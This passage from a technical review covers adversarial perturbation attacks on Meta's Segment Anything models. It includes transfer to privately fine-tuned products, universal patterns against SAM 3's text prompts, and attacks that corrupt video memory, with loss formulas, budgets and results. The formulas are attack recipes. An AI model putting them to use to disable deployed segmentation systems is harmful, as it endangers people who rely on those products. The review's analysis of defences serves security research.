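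Imposed masks also transferred poorly. Zheng and colleagues computed the perturbation on the smallest SAM and applied it to the two larger ones, and overlap with the target mask fell from 76 percent to 26 and 23 percent. An improved version of the attack reached 31 and 27 percent. Some of this overlap is probably accidental, because two unrelated masks around the same point share some pixels. Even a poorly tuned version scored 14 and 13 percent.

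Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that steering features towards a target transfers better than pushing them away from the original. The two findings are compatible if they measure different things. A perturbation can fail to produce the target mask on another model and still ruin the original object's mask. Transfer is therefore a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who needs a particular wrong mask than for one who only needs a bad mask.

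### Hiding one region

Attacks on the encoder usually damage the entire image, which makes them conspicuous. If a photograph of a busy street produces almost no masks, even simple software can raise an alarm. Shen, Li and Wang developed a more selective attack that hides whatever lies in a chosen rectangle R. It minimises

the average of L(p, x + δ) over all clicks p in R

where L is the Attack-SAM objective. Testing every pixel would take too long, so they used an evenly spaced grid of clicks as a sample. Clicks outside the rectangle do not appear in the objective, so the attack has no incentive to spoil the rest of the image. In their example, a corgi can no longer be segmented while the objects around it still can.

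The test used 200 photographs from SA-1B, Meta's training set for SAM, with random clicks inside the rectangle. On the smallest SAM, the attack cut the overlap with the original mask to 3.0 percent at a budget of 2/255 and to 1.5 percent at 8/255. Attack-SAM, aimed at the centre of the rectangle, cut it to 20.6 and 4.3 percent at the same budgets. Sampling the whole region therefore matters most when the budget is small, since targeting a single well-placed click works nearly as well when the budget is large.

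The region attack uses the decoder and its prompts, although Croce and Hein had shown that an attack can work without them. Prompts are useful to an attacker who wants to spare part of the image. Features in one part of SAM's grid contain information from the whole image, so the attacker can't cleanly select the features of the corgi. Clicks and masks specify more directly what should disappear. Shen, Li and Wang tested only clicks, so it is not known whether a box around the corgi would make SAM segment it again.

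### One perturbation for every image

In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to disable SAM on any image and for any prompt with one fixed pattern. Their budget was 10/255, slightly larger than in most of the other studies. For each training image, they place ten random prompts and merge the resulting masks into a rough map of what SAM regards as objects. The attack then minimises

D(S_object, −τ) + D(S_background, +τ) + λ · [D(low(x), low(x + δ)) − μ · D(high(x), high(x + δ))]

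where D is the mean squared difference and τ, λ and μ are fixed positive numbers. The first two terms push the scores of object pixels below zero and those of background pixels above it. The bracket deals with texture. It splits an image into coarse structure (low) and fine detail (high), then penalises changes to the structure and rewards changes to the detail. Zhou, Song and colleagues added it because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

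They computed each pattern from 100 images and tested it on 2,000 others. The results below are for the smallest SAM, with each pattern tested on the same type of prompt (clicks or boxes) used to compute it.

| Prompt and source of the pattern | ADE20K (mIoU, %) | COCO (mIoU, %) | SA-1B (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click, no attack | 65.4 | 62.8 | 77.2 |
| One click, pattern from SA-1B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
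| One click, pattern from COCO | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One box, no attack | 74.6 | 79.0 | 89.4 |
| One box, pattern from SA-1B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 5.2 |
| One box, pattern from COCO | 1.5 | 3.0 | 9.2 |

When prompted with single clicks, SAM stopped working on all three datasets, almost regardless of which photographs the attacker had used. SAM resisted the attack better when prompted with boxes, and the attack's success then depended more on the choice of photographs. A fourth dataset, Cityscapes, consists of street scenes and belongs with the evidence on driving.

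A single pattern does not always work equally well for clicks and boxes. Patterns computed with clicks lowered the mIoU for boxes on COCO by only 22 points on average, to about 57 percent, while patterns computed with boxes lowered the mIoU for clicks by 46 points. An attacker can avoid this weakness by computing the pattern with five clicks and five boxes. This lowered the COCO scores by 61 points for clicks and 72 for boxes, which is close to total failure for both.

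DarkSAM's lead over earlier attacks was also probably smaller than it looks. Zhou, Song and colleagues turned Attack-SAM and several other methods into universal attacks, but none lowered the ADE20K score for single clicks by as much as 5 points, compared with 65 for DarkSAM. They left out Croce and Hein's encoder attack, whose universal pattern had already lowered an ADE20K score from 60 to 11 percent against the largest SAM, with a smaller perturbation budget. DarkSAM was less effective against the middle-sized SAM than the smallest, lowering their scores for clicks on SA-1B by 48 and 77 points respectively.

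### Why extra clicks don't help

When SAM gets a mask wrong, users usually click again. Zhou, Song and colleagues tried this on clean images and on images altered by DarkSAM. The extra clicks improved the masks on the clean images, but SAM still failed to segment the objects in the altered ones. They show this result only in pictures and do not explain it.

SAM's design suggests an explanation. The prompt encoder never reads the image, so a perturbation can affect a mask only by changing the image features. A click supplies a position, and the decoder uses the features to work out which other positions belong with it. If the features no longer distinguish the object from its surroundings, a second click supplies another position but doesn't restore that distinction.

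Attack-SAM also works through the image features, yet a click away from the targeted point often still produced a mask. This is probably because Attack-SAM damages less of the feature grid than DarkSAM does. It only has to break whatever one click depends on, while a DarkSAM pattern has to work against ten random prompts on every training image, which favours damage across the whole grid.

Croce and Hein found much the same thing with up to four clicks on the object and four outside it. The extra clicks, which they placed at random, did not generally recover the mask, especially at 8/255. A user who always clicks where the mask is wrong might do better, but an automatic pipeline has no such user. If its software responds to a poor mask by adding prompts, it will usually take more time and still produce a poor mask.

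### From public SAM to a private model

Apart from Zheng and colleagues' tests on larger models, the attacks so far assume that the attacker can compute gradients on the target model. Someone who attacks a commercial product often has only the public SAM. The region attack was much weaker when Shen, Li and Wang computed perturbations on the smallest SAM at 8/255 and applied them to the largest, where 41 percent of the mask overlap remained instead of 1.5 percent.

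They improved this by randomly changing the strength of the image's coarse and fine components while computing the perturbation. A perturbation that still works after such changes is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one model. This reduced the overlap on the largest SAM to 9 percent. They then tried the same perturbations on several relatives of SAM, again without access to those models' gradients.

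| Target model | Overlap left at 2/255 (%) | Overlap left at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, largest | 45.0 | 9.3 |
| HQ-SAM, smallest | 51.6 | 2.6 |
| HQ-SAM, largest | 71.0 | 29.5 |
| MobileSAM | 72.9 | 57.0 |
| Fast-SAM, larger version | 67.5 | 55.4 |
| EfficientSAM, larger version | 11.8 | 11.6 |

HQ-SAM keeps SAM's trained weights and adds a small component for sharper outlines. Its smallest version therefore has the same encoder as the model the attacker used, and it failed almost completely. MobileSAM has a small new encoder that its developers trained to imitate SAM's, and it kept more than half of its mask overlap. However, MobileSAM seems about as easy to break as SAM for an attacker who has its weights. When Zhou, Song and colleagues attacked it with DarkSAM, the ADE20K score for single clicks fell from 64 percent to below 1 percent with the best pattern.

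Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 or 16/255 made almost no difference to EfficientSAM's overlap scores, so something other than the perturbation may be keeping them low. Shen, Li and Wang do not report the unperturbed score needed to check this. They also uploaded a few selected images to Meta's public SAM demo, where some of the attacks worked, but not at every point in the region. They suggest that the website may preprocess images or use some other countermeasure.

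None of these relatives is a specialised model that a company has trained on private images. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, studied that case. Their attacker has the public SAM and the image to be altered. The attacker has neither the company's model nor its training data, and doesn't even know what task the model performs. With f for the private model and Loss for its error on its own task, the goal is to maximise

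Loss(f(x), f(x + δ)), with δ computed from x and the public SAM alone.

According to Xia and colleagues, companies that adapt SAM typically fine-tune the public image encoder but train a new prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. The image encoder is then the only part of the product that resembles a public model, so the attack focuses on its features.

Fine-tuning still hinders these attacks, because the public encoder's gradients no longer match the private encoder's. Many attacks move each pixel value up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the two encoders' gradients were unrelated, about half of these moves would go in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning doesn't change the gradients that much, but Xia and colleagues show that attacking the public encoder's features inevitably leads the attacker away from the best direction.

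They have two answers to this problem. One is to prepare a better starting point. Before seeing the target image, the attacker uses ordinary images to compute a universal pattern that already does damage and that a few further updates turn into a strong attack. In symbols, the second requirement is to maximise the average over many images of

Loss(E(x), E(x + U(δ)))

where U(δ) is the pattern after those updates and Loss here measures the change in the features. Xia and colleagues expect such a pattern to exploit weaknesses that were in SAM from the beginning and that fine-tuning leaves in place. Preparing it takes a lot of computation, but the attacker only has to do it once.

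Xia and colleagues also add noise while computing the final perturbation, to imitate the unknown difference between the two sets of gradients. This makes the attack less reliant on details of the public encoder that fine-tuning may have changed. They report that the combined method misleads a range of fine-tuned models, and that adding it to existing transfer attacks makes them much stronger.

Keeping the training data and the final weights secret is therefore not a reliable defence for a product based on SAM. The attacker also does not need thousands of test queries, which the owner might notice. The damage probably depends on how much training has changed SAM's encoder. A company that leaves the encoder unchanged is in much the same position as the smallest HQ-SAM, while one that replaces it is closer to MobileSAM. A company that fine-tunes it is presumably somewhere in between.

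A product's owner can test more easily than an attacker whether perturbations computed on the public SAM also work against the product. The owner only needs to add them to the product's test images and compare the scores with and without them. A large drop would show that the product is vulnerable, but a small one would not rule out a better attack.

### What changed with SAM 2 and SAM 3

SAM 2 and SAM 3 have new image encoders, so perturbations computed on SAM may not transfer to them, as with any other unfamiliar encoder. DarkSAM, for instance, is weak against SAM 2. But Meta has also published the weights of SAM 2 and SAM 3, so an attacker can compute new perturbations directly on those models.

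All prompts to the newer models still start from the same image features, which is what made these attacks possible. SAM 3 also accepts phrases as prompts, so an attacker has more kinds of prompt to cover. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a universal attack on SAM 3 and illustrates it with points, boxes and text.

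## Attacks on text prompts in SAM 3

Before SAM 3, segmenting an image from a text phrase usually took two models. A detector drew a box around what the phrase described, and SAM outlined the object in the box. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) describes an attack on this kind of system, using 100 photographs of single people and boxes from a tool called LangSAM. The box stayed fixed during the attack, so the results apply only to SAM, not to the detector.

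SAM 3 performs both steps in one model, so a single perturbation can disrupt both. Two groups published universal attacks on it in August and September 2026. Both attacks alter the image and leave the user's phrase unchanged. The groups had white-box access and tested on general photographs and videos, not driving or pathology data.

### From phrase to mask

SAM 3 produces 200 candidate masks for each phrase. Each mask has its own match score, and all 200 share one presence score. In their evaluation, Carion and colleagues count a mask only if its match score times the presence score exceeds 0.5.

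A bus with a match score of 0.90 passes if the presence score is 0.95, because the product of the two scores is 0.86. If the presence score drops to 0.40, the product is 0.36 and the bus fails. Every other candidate fails too, since even the maximum match score of 1 would give a product of only 0.40.

An attacker who can also lower the match score doesn't have to lower the presence score as far. The bus still passes if only the presence score drops to 0.60, which gives a product of 0.54, or if only the match score drops to 0.75, which gives 0.71. If both drop, the product is 0.45 and the model discards the bus.

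A click or box that picks out one object in a single image avoids this weakness. Carion and colleagues set the presence score to 1 in that case, because the user has already shown that the object is there. They suggest doing the same for phrases in counting tasks where the concept is known to be present. A developer could use this setting to defend against attacks on the presence score, but it would also remove SAM 3's main protection against false detections.

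### Universal Concept Disruption

Wang and colleagues call their attack Universal Concept Disruption. It computes one pattern for all images and phrases by minimising

0.5 · L_score + 0.15 · L_area + 0.5 · L_dice − D_feat

averaged over the training images. L_score penalises the ten highest final scores if they exceed a set margin. L_area is the average size of the three top-scoring masks, so minimising it makes them shrink. L_dice measures how much those masks still overlap with the best masks from the clean image. D_feat is the relative change in the image features, which the attack tries to make as large as possible, hence the minus sign.

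Half of the 100 training images came from LVIS, a set of photographs with over a thousand object categories, and half from SACo-Silver, which Meta released with SAM 3. Each image had up to four phrases, all naming things in the picture. Wang and colleagues then tested the pattern on 100 other images from each of five datasets, repeating the sampling three times.

One of the two metrics they report is average precision (AP), which summarises how many of the candidate masks are correct, averaged over several thresholds for overlap with the true mask. The test discards candidates with a final score below 0.5, so a modest drop in score can remove a mask from the calculation.

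The other metric, cgF1, combines mask accuracy with how well SAM 3 predicts whether the concept is present. The mask factor is 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct masks, FP the number of false masks and FN the number of missed objects. If SAM 3 finds two of three buses and adds one false mask, this factor is 4/6, or 0.67. If the correlation between predicted and actual presence is 0.80, cgF1 is 100 × 4/6 × 0.80, or about 53. The metric requires test phrases for both present and absent things, so Wang and colleagues could compute it on only two of the five datasets.

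| Dataset | AP, clean | AP, attacked | cgF1, clean | cgF1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 65.68 | 18.69 | 56.43 | 17.40 |
| LVIS | 64.00 | 30.51 | 44.21 | 23.57 |
| RefCOCO | 57.30 | 13.77 | – | – |
| PhraseCut | 34.34 | 9.44 | – | – |
| OpenImages | 75.85 | 21.23 | – | – |
| Average | 59.43 | 18.73 | 50.32 | 20.49 |

The pattern did the least damage on LVIS, even though half the training images came from there, so its effect doesn't depend on training with similar photographs. The damage increased with the perturbation budget. Halving the budget to 4/255 left AP at 56.73, and doubling it to 16/255 reduced AP to 5.81.

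### How much the presence score matters

The presence score plays a smaller role in Wang and colleagues' ablation than their description of it suggests. They present it as a critical new weakness that can turn off every mask.

| Scores that the attack lowers | AP | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| Presence score only | 57.34 | 45.03 |
| Match scores only | 37.45 | 32.33 |
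| Both | 18.73 | 20.49 |

Attacking the presence score alone lowered SAM 3's AP by only 2 points, compared with 22 for the match scores alone and 41 for both. Multiplying the two scores can explain part of the difference, because two moderate drops can push a candidate below 0.5 when neither would do so alone. But Wang and colleagues don't say whether the two partial attacks kept the other three loss terms. If they didn't, those terms could also explain some of the full attack's larger effect. If they did, the presence-only result is hard to explain, since damage to the image features should have lowered AP by much more than 2 points.

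Several other results suggest that the image features matter most. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other term. An adapted version of Xia and colleagues' 2024 feature attack, which predates SAM 3, reduced AP to 21.76, only 3 points higher than the new attack did. A pattern trained with a grid of clicks instead of phrases reduced AP to 26.42. AP still fell to 27.71 when Wang and colleagues shuffled the training phrases between images, so that a photograph of a dog might come with the phrase "red bicycle".

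Phrases still help the attacker. Training with one correct phrase per image lowered AP only to 46.00, while training with four lowered it to 18.73. The most plausible explanation is that the attack works mainly by damaging image features, and that training with phrases steers this damage towards whatever lowers the final scores. Protecting only the presence score would probably leave most of the weakness in place.

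### Transfer and defences

Wang and colleagues applied the same pattern to SAM 3.1 without recomputing it. AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66, a 70 percent loss that is about the same as on SAM 3, and cgF1 fell from 51.72 to 20.24. This is an easy case of transfer because SAM 3.1 is an update of the same model, so it is little evidence of how well the pattern would work on a product whose owner has retrained the image encoder. In video, adding the pattern to only the first of 15 frames lowered AP on the remaining clean frames by 4 points.

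Two defences were tried on images. The first queried SAM 3 with four wordings of each phrase, some of which added "a photo of" or "all", and kept masks whose average score passed the threshold. The second retrained the detector's later stages, including the presence score, on both clean and attacked images, and left the image and text encoders unchanged.

| Defence | AP, clean | AP, attacked | cgF1, clean | cgF1, attacked |
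|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | 50.32 | 20.49 |
| Four wordings | 16.55 | 2.03 | 12.81 | 4.53 |
| Retrained detector | 60.62 | 20.84 | 48.90 | 17.21 |

Using four wordings of the prompt reduced accuracy on clean images more than the attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended model. Retraining preserved accuracy on clean images, but it recovered only 2 points of AP under attack and slightly lowered cgF1. One would expect this if the encoder's features are already damaged when they reach the retrained part.

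Wang and colleagues also computed a new pattern against the retrained model, to imitate an attacker who knows about the defence. The new pattern was weaker than the old one, leaving AP at 32.28. Such an attacker can reuse the old pattern, so the higher AP reflects a poorly optimised attack rather than real protection.

For video, they added a filter that keeps an object only if its recent scores stay high and its mask overlaps with the previous one. When the attack covered the first frame, the filter reduced the loss from 4.00 to 2.54 points of AP. But this smaller loss is no use, because the filter lowered AP from 47.45 to 31.44 on clean videos and from 43.45 to 28.90 on attacked ones.

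A check that does not share SAM 3's image encoder might do better. Carion and colleagues replaced the presence score with the output of a separate language model that they had fine-tuned to inspect images, which raised cgF1 on clean images from 54.0 to 61.2. Under attack, such a model could flag the failure if it detected a bus where SAM 3 returned nothing, but it would not repair the masks. Neither attack study tested such a check.

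### One pattern for phrases, clicks and boxes

Zhou, Hu and colleagues designed their attack, AdvPCS, to produce a single pattern that works against any kind of prompt. For each training frame, the attack tries several prompts of each kind: phrases reworded by a language model, clicks on the left, centre or right of the object, and boxes in three sizes. It then picks the phrase, click and box that SAM 3 responds to most confidently, on the assumption that a pattern that defeats these will also defeat easier prompts.

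For the chosen prompts, it minimises

(r_phrase − τ)² + (r_click − τ)² + (r_box − τ)²

where r is the raw presence score and τ is about −4.6, equivalent to a probability of 1 percent. A similar sum lowers the match scores, with five times the weight on boxes because they were the hardest to attack. Further terms keep the three kinds of prompt failing to a similar degree and disrupt SAM 3's video memory.

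On still frames from SA-Co, Meta's dataset for SAM 3, the attack lowered the model's mIoU with phrase prompts from 87.54 to 0.07 percent. On frames from three other video datasets, mIoU under attack was below 1 percent with click prompts and between 4 and 8 percent with box prompts. With phrase prompts on SA-Co frames, the attack also reduced mIoU to 0.61 percent for SAM 3.1 and 11.19 percent for EfficientSAM3, a smaller related model.

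Zhou, Hu and colleagues conclude that phrases are the most vulnerable kind of prompt, probably because they depend more on recognising what an object is. Their main results can't establish this, because part of the difference could come from the data. They tested phrases only on SA-Co, which also supplied the training videos, and clicks and boxes only on other datasets.

They also tried two defences, but neither helped. Adding splashes or changing the colour saturation lowered mIoU on clean images from about 70 to 40 percent, and mIoU on attacked images stayed below 15 percent. Removing up to 60 percent of the model's weights lowered mIoU on clean images to below 5 percent, so the model barely worked even without an attack.

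The two attacks look very different in strength, but so do the conditions under which the groups tested them.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhou, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Training for images | 100 images, two updates each | 1,500 frames, 15 passes |
| Prompts tested | Phrases | Phrases, clicks and boxes |
| Main measure | AP and cgF1 | mIoU |

Neither study tested the other's attack, but both adapted UAP-SAM2, an earlier universal attack on SAM 2, to SAM 3 and tested it. In the August study, it lowered AP only from 59.43 to 56.82. In the September study, it reduced the mIoU for phrases on SA-Co videos from 68.48 to 1.18 percent, almost as low as AdvPCS did. The larger budget and the different metric may explain some of the difference, but training length probably matters a great deal. If each frame counts as one update, the September training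 for images took 22,500 updates, compared with about 200 in August.

The older attacks' poor results in the August study are therefore weak evidence that SAM 3 resists them. Wang and colleagues' finding that a budget of 4/255 is almost harmless is also weak evidence of resistance, since Zhou, Hu and colleagues report substantial damage at that budget. An attacker can also run more than 200 updates.

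### Finding things that are not there

An attacker might instead want SAM 3 to outline an object that is absent. Suppose a picture contains a fox but no dog, and the fox gets a match score of 0.90 for the phrase "dog". Multiplying this by a presence score of 0.10 gives 0.09, so SAM 3 returns nothing. If a perturbation raised the presence score to 0.60, the product would be 0.54 and SAM 3 would outline the fox as a dog.

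SAM 3's training may make this easier. When Carion and colleagues introduced the presence score, they stopped training the match scores on images where the concept was absent, so only the presence score learned to reject those phrases. This gave better results than training both to reject them (a cgF1 of 54.0 compared with 52.2), but it could leave some match scores high for absent concepts, with only the presence score to suppress them. However, Wang and colleagues' attack on the presence score alone achieved little, so that score may be hard to change much by itself.

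SAM 3 already makes such mistakes without an attacker. The correlation between predicted and actual presence is 0.82 on SACo-Gold, compared with 0.94 for people, and falls to 0.70 on one subset of everyday objects. Carion and colleagues reduced these errors by training on phrases that had fooled earlier versions of the model. In an experiment with a smaller version, training with 30 such phrases per image raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68. But this training used ordinary images, so the improvement may not carry over to images that someone has altered.

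Neither of the two attack studies measured this failure. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude it, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues only lower the presence score and report no test with absent concepts. The closest earlier result is Zhang and colleagues' attack on the original SAM, which produced masks of chosen shapes. But SAM returns a mask for any click, so that attack did not have to make the model treat an absent object as present.

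Wang and colleagues include absent phrases in their cgF1 scores on SACo-Gold and LVIS, but report only the product of the metric's two factors. False detections and missing masks both lower cgF1, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether the pattern also makes SAM 3 find things that aren't there. Reporting the two factors separately would answer that for the existing attack. Testing a deliberate attempt to cause false detections would require a new perturbation that raises SAM 3's detection scores. SACo-Gold already has the test data, since 84 percent of its image and phrase pairs name something that is not in the picture.

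## Attacks that spread from frame to frame in video

When segmenting video, SAM 2 and SAM 3 store the masks they produce and use them to segment later frames, so an error in one frame can spread to later ones. Masks stored before an attack can also help correct these errors. Two universal attacks, UAP-SAM2 (October 2025) and AUV (2026), show when each effect is stronger. Both attacks used white-box access and were tested on general videos, with no dedicated driving or pathology data.

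### Five frames in the memory bank

Suppose a user clicks on a cyclist in frame 1 and SAM 2 outlines her correctly. The memory encoder, as Ravi and colleagues describe it, shrinks the mask to the size of the feature grid, adds it cell by cell to the frame's image features, and merges the two with a few convolutions. The result, E₁, records what the frame looked like and which cells belonged to the cyclist. SAM 2 also stores an object pointer, a vector of 256 numbers from the mask decoder that summarises the object. Because the user prompted frame 1, E₁ stays in the memory bank.

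Frame 2 has no prompt. Memory attention compares the frame's features with E₁ and highlights the cells that resemble the cyclist, and the decoder outlines her again. The memory encoder turns this mask into E₂ and adds it to the queue of recent frames.

Now an attacker alters frame 3 so that the mask moves onto a parked van. The memory encoder processes this mask like any other, so E₃ marks the van's cells as the object. The object pointer for frame 3 also describes the van.

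Frame 4 is clean, and its features match the cyclist in E₁ and E₂ but also the van in E₃. Frame 4 probably resembles frame 3 most closely, since little moves in a thirtieth of a second. The mask may return to the cyclist, stay on the van or cover some of both. If it stays on the van, the bank holds two correct entries and two wrong ones when frame 5 arrives, and another wrong mask becomes more likely.

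If the errors continue, all six recent entries show the van by frame 9, and only E₁ still shows the cyclist. If SAM 2 recovers on frame 4, it last reads E₃ on frame 9.

When SAM 2 predicts that the object is hidden, it adds a learned marker to the stored features. SAM 3's tracker keeps only frames in which the object is confidently present in its memory bank, according to Carion and colleagues. This filtering should help when a mask vanishes briefly, since older, correct entries remain in the bank. It doesn't help when the model produces a confident mask of the wrong object.

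### Why one bad frame does little

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that DarkSAM is much less effective against SAM 2 than against the original SAM. At a budget of 10/255, it lowered SAM's average score on two video datasets by 98.25 percent of its clean value, but SAM 2's by only 22.26 percent.

They attribute the difference largely to memory. SAM 2 keeps using the prompt from the first frame, and features from earlier frames help it find the object again. To test this, they altered one randomly chosen frame in the middle of a video, and the mask on that frame stayed largely intact. When they altered the preceding frames, the mask on the current frame became noticeably worse. They illustrate both results with example pictures rather than scores.

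However, memory can't fully explain DarkSAM's weakness against SAM 2, because the attack was about as weak on single frames, where the memory bank is empty, as on videos. In a later comparison, Zhou and colleagues optimised DarkSAM against the smallest SAM 2 and tested it on both. SAM 2 scored an mIoU of 64, 53 and 64 percent on frames from three datasets, and 68, 57 and 52 percent on the corresponding videos. Its newer image encoder and more varied training data probably account for much of its resistance to the attack.

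### UAP-SAM2

UAP-SAM2 is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame of any video. To make it work for many prompts, Zhou and colleagues divide each training frame into regions and place a random prompt in each one. They tried between 8 and 512 regions and got the best results with 256.

The attack combines three objectives. The first is to make the model mistake the object for background by pushing the scores of the object's pixels towards background values, especially for pixels near the boundary between the two classes.

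The second objective shifts the image features. It lowers the ratio

exp(cos(E(x̃ᵢ), eᵢ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(E(x̃ᵢ), E(xₖ)) / τ)

where E(x̃ᵢ) stands for the features of the altered frame, eᵢ for the average features of several randomly modified copies of the clean frame, and xₖ for frames from other videos. Cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and τ is a constant. The ratio falls when the altered frame's features become less like those of the original frame and more like those of unrelated footage.

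The third objective lowers the average of

cos(E(x̃ᵢ₊₁), E(x̃ᵢ))

which measures how similar the features of neighbouring frames are. SAM 2 finds the object by matching the current frame with stored ones, so the match should get worse as this similarity falls. It may seem odd that adding the same pattern to two similar frames can push their features apart. But the encoder is not linear, so small differences between the frames can change the pattern's effect. Zhou and colleagues report that the similarity to neighbouring frames and to the first frame falls progressively during an attacked video, which they call an avalanche effect.

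The attack was tested on 15 consecutive frames from each of 100 videos per dataset. The table gives the mIoU under attack, in percent, with a click on the first frame as the prompt.

| Dataset | SAM 2, tiny | SAM 2, small | SAM 2.1, tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 37.0 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| DAVIS | 42.5 | 40.9 | 52.1 |
| MOSE | 33.7 | 37.0 | 52.5 |

Without an attack, the average score was above 76 percent across these three datasets and three sets of single frames taken from them. Zhou and colleagues show the clean scores for each dataset only in a chart. They also report a drop of 45.79 percent on DAVIS. If that figure refers to the tiny SAM 2 and is relative to the clean score, the clean score would be about 78 percent. UAP-SAM2 does serious damage, but SAM 2 still finds a good part of many objects.

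The attack by Zhou and colleagues sometimes did more damage to single frames, where there was no memory to disrupt, than to videos. SAM 2.1 averaged 39.2 percent on attacked single frames and 49.0 percent on attacked videos, and on YouTube-VOS all three models scored lower on attacked single frames. These scores don't fully support their claim that the attack is consistently stronger on videos, which they take as evidence that it disrupts the connection between frames. Much of the damage probably comes from the first two objectives, which don't need a video.

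### Corrupting the first memory

Shen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks focus too much on the visible mask. The memory encoder receives the soft values from which the model derives that mask, not the mask's ones and zeros. If an attack lowers the object's pixels to a raw score of −1 while the background stays at −10, the visible mask is empty because both scores are below zero. But the corresponding soft values are 0.27 and 0.00005, so the object still stands out in the stored features, and the model may recover it on a later frame.

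Their attack, AUV, therefore works on the stored features themselves. Let E₁ be the memory of the clean first frame, Ẽ₁ the memory of the altered frame, and E₁^∅ the memory that the clean frame would produce with an empty mask. The first stage minimises

‖Ẽ₁ − E₁^∅‖² / hwc + exp(−10 · ‖Ẽ₁ − E₁‖² / hwc)

where h, w and c are the height, width and depth of the feature grid, so that each fraction is a mean squared difference. The first term pulls the memory towards one that contains no object. The second pushes it away from the correct memory. That term is 1 when Ẽ₁ and E₁ are identical, 0.37 when their mean squared difference is 0.1, and below 0.01 when it is 0.5, so it mainly matters until the two memories are clearly different.

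The second stage targets the features after memory attention has marked the object in them. With Ãᵢ for these features in frame i and μ̃ᵢ for their average over all locations, it minimises

Lᵢ = (1/hwc) · Σ ‖Ãᵢ(x, y) − μ̃ᵢ‖²

where the sum covers every location (x, y). This is the variance across the frame. If one feature has the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four locations, the object is easy to find at the fourth. The average is 2 and the variance is 12. If the attack turns the values into 2, 2, 2 and 2, the variance is zero and nothing distinguishes the object from its surroundings. The decoder then produces a poor mask, which goes into the memory bank and makes the next frame harder too.

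Training starts with the first stage alone, because a clean first memory would otherwise keep restoring the object that the second stage is meant to flatten. AUV then minimises the sum of Lᵢ over all later frames plus 0.1 times the first-stage loss. The result is one fixed pattern, which the attacker adds to every frame.

Shen and colleagues trained AUV and several older attacks on SAM 3 with the same videos, the same number of passes and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table shows J&F for every dataset except YouTube-VOS, for which it shows a closely related score.

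| Dataset and first-frame prompt | Clean | UAP-SAM2 | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS17, mask | 92.2 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| DAVIS17, box | 89.1 | 47.4 | 7.6 |
| DAVIS17, click | 72.1 | 23.9 | 7.1 |
| YouTube-VOS 2019, mask | 89.7 | 46.3 | 14.0 |
| MOSEv1, mask | 78.4 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| MOSEv2, mask | 60.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

AUV outperforms UAP-SAM2 by the widest margin when the user supplies a complete mask on the first frame. When the user supplies only a click, UAP-SAM2 is already very damaging. A complete mask gives the model the correct outline, so an attack that mainly corrupts the first outline is probably less effective.

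The lead is small on MOSEv2, where AUV unexpectedly lowered the score further at a budget of 4/255, to 21.0, than at 10/255. Objects in the MOSE videos often disappear and return, so when an attack erases every mask, the empty masks may be scored as correct on frames where the object is absent. On DAVIS17 with masks, the score under attack rose as the budget shrank, as expected, from 12.3 at 8/255 to 18.1 at 6/255 and 55.6 at 4/255.

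The same procedure works on other video models. It lowered SAM 2.1's score on DAVIS17 from 89.0 to 12.1. The scores of two older models with memory also fell, Cutie's from 87.9 to 18.3 and XMem's from 86.2 to 24.0.

### Altering only some of the frames

If the attacker alters every frame, each frame might fail by itself, so a low score isn't enough to show that errors spread through memory. Shen and colleagues also altered only the first frame or only the later ones. The scores here are J&F scores for SAM 3 on DAVIS17, where the score without an attack is 92.2.

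| Frames used in training | First frame altered | Later frames altered | All frames altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later only | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both (AUV) | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

With AUV, altering the first frame lowered the score to 23.3, even though all later frames were clean. This is the clearest evidence that memory can carry an error through a video. The earlier finding that a single bad frame has little effect applies to a frame in the middle, whose memory soon drops out of the bank.

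Protecting only the prompted frame would not be enough. A clean first frame gave almost no protection when the attacker altered all the later ones, and the score still fell to 9.6. The correct memory remains in the bank, but the features of the current frame no longer match it.

Altering more frames can weaken an attack. The pattern trained only on later frames became less effective when Shen and colleagues also added it to the first frame (28.9 instead of 13.6), possibly because the stored and current features then contained similar distortions and matched each other better.

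First-frame attacks seem to matter less when SAM 3 is prompted with a phrase. Universal Concept Disruption did little harm to later frames when it altered only the first. Even when it altered 14 frames, Wang and colleagues measured a loss of only 10 points of AP on the clean 15th frame. This is not a direct comparison with AUV, because the attack and the metric are different. But a phrase also lets SAM 3's detector examine every new frame, so it can find an object again once the frames are clean, whereas a mask prompt relies on the tracker.

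This repair can't work while every frame contains the pattern, because the detector and tracker share an image encoder. With phrase prompts, AUV lowered cgF1 from 29.3 to 0.1 on videos from SA-V, the dataset Meta built for SAM 2. It did so mainly by stopping SAM 3 from finding objects. The detection score fell from 44.7 to 1.2, while the score for linking objects across frames fell from 83.2 to 64.3.

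Memory makes AUV's damage last across video frames, but the attack also works on still images. With box prompts on ADE20K, it lowered SAM 3's mIoU from 81.4 to 15.8. The features stored in memory include the frame's image features, so training a pattern to corrupt memory also trains it to damage those image features.

### How soon a mask fails and for how long

An average score may not show when a mask fails, because a tracker that loses an object halfway through a video may score the same as one that produces mediocre masks throughout. Shen and colleagues therefore measure latency and coverage.

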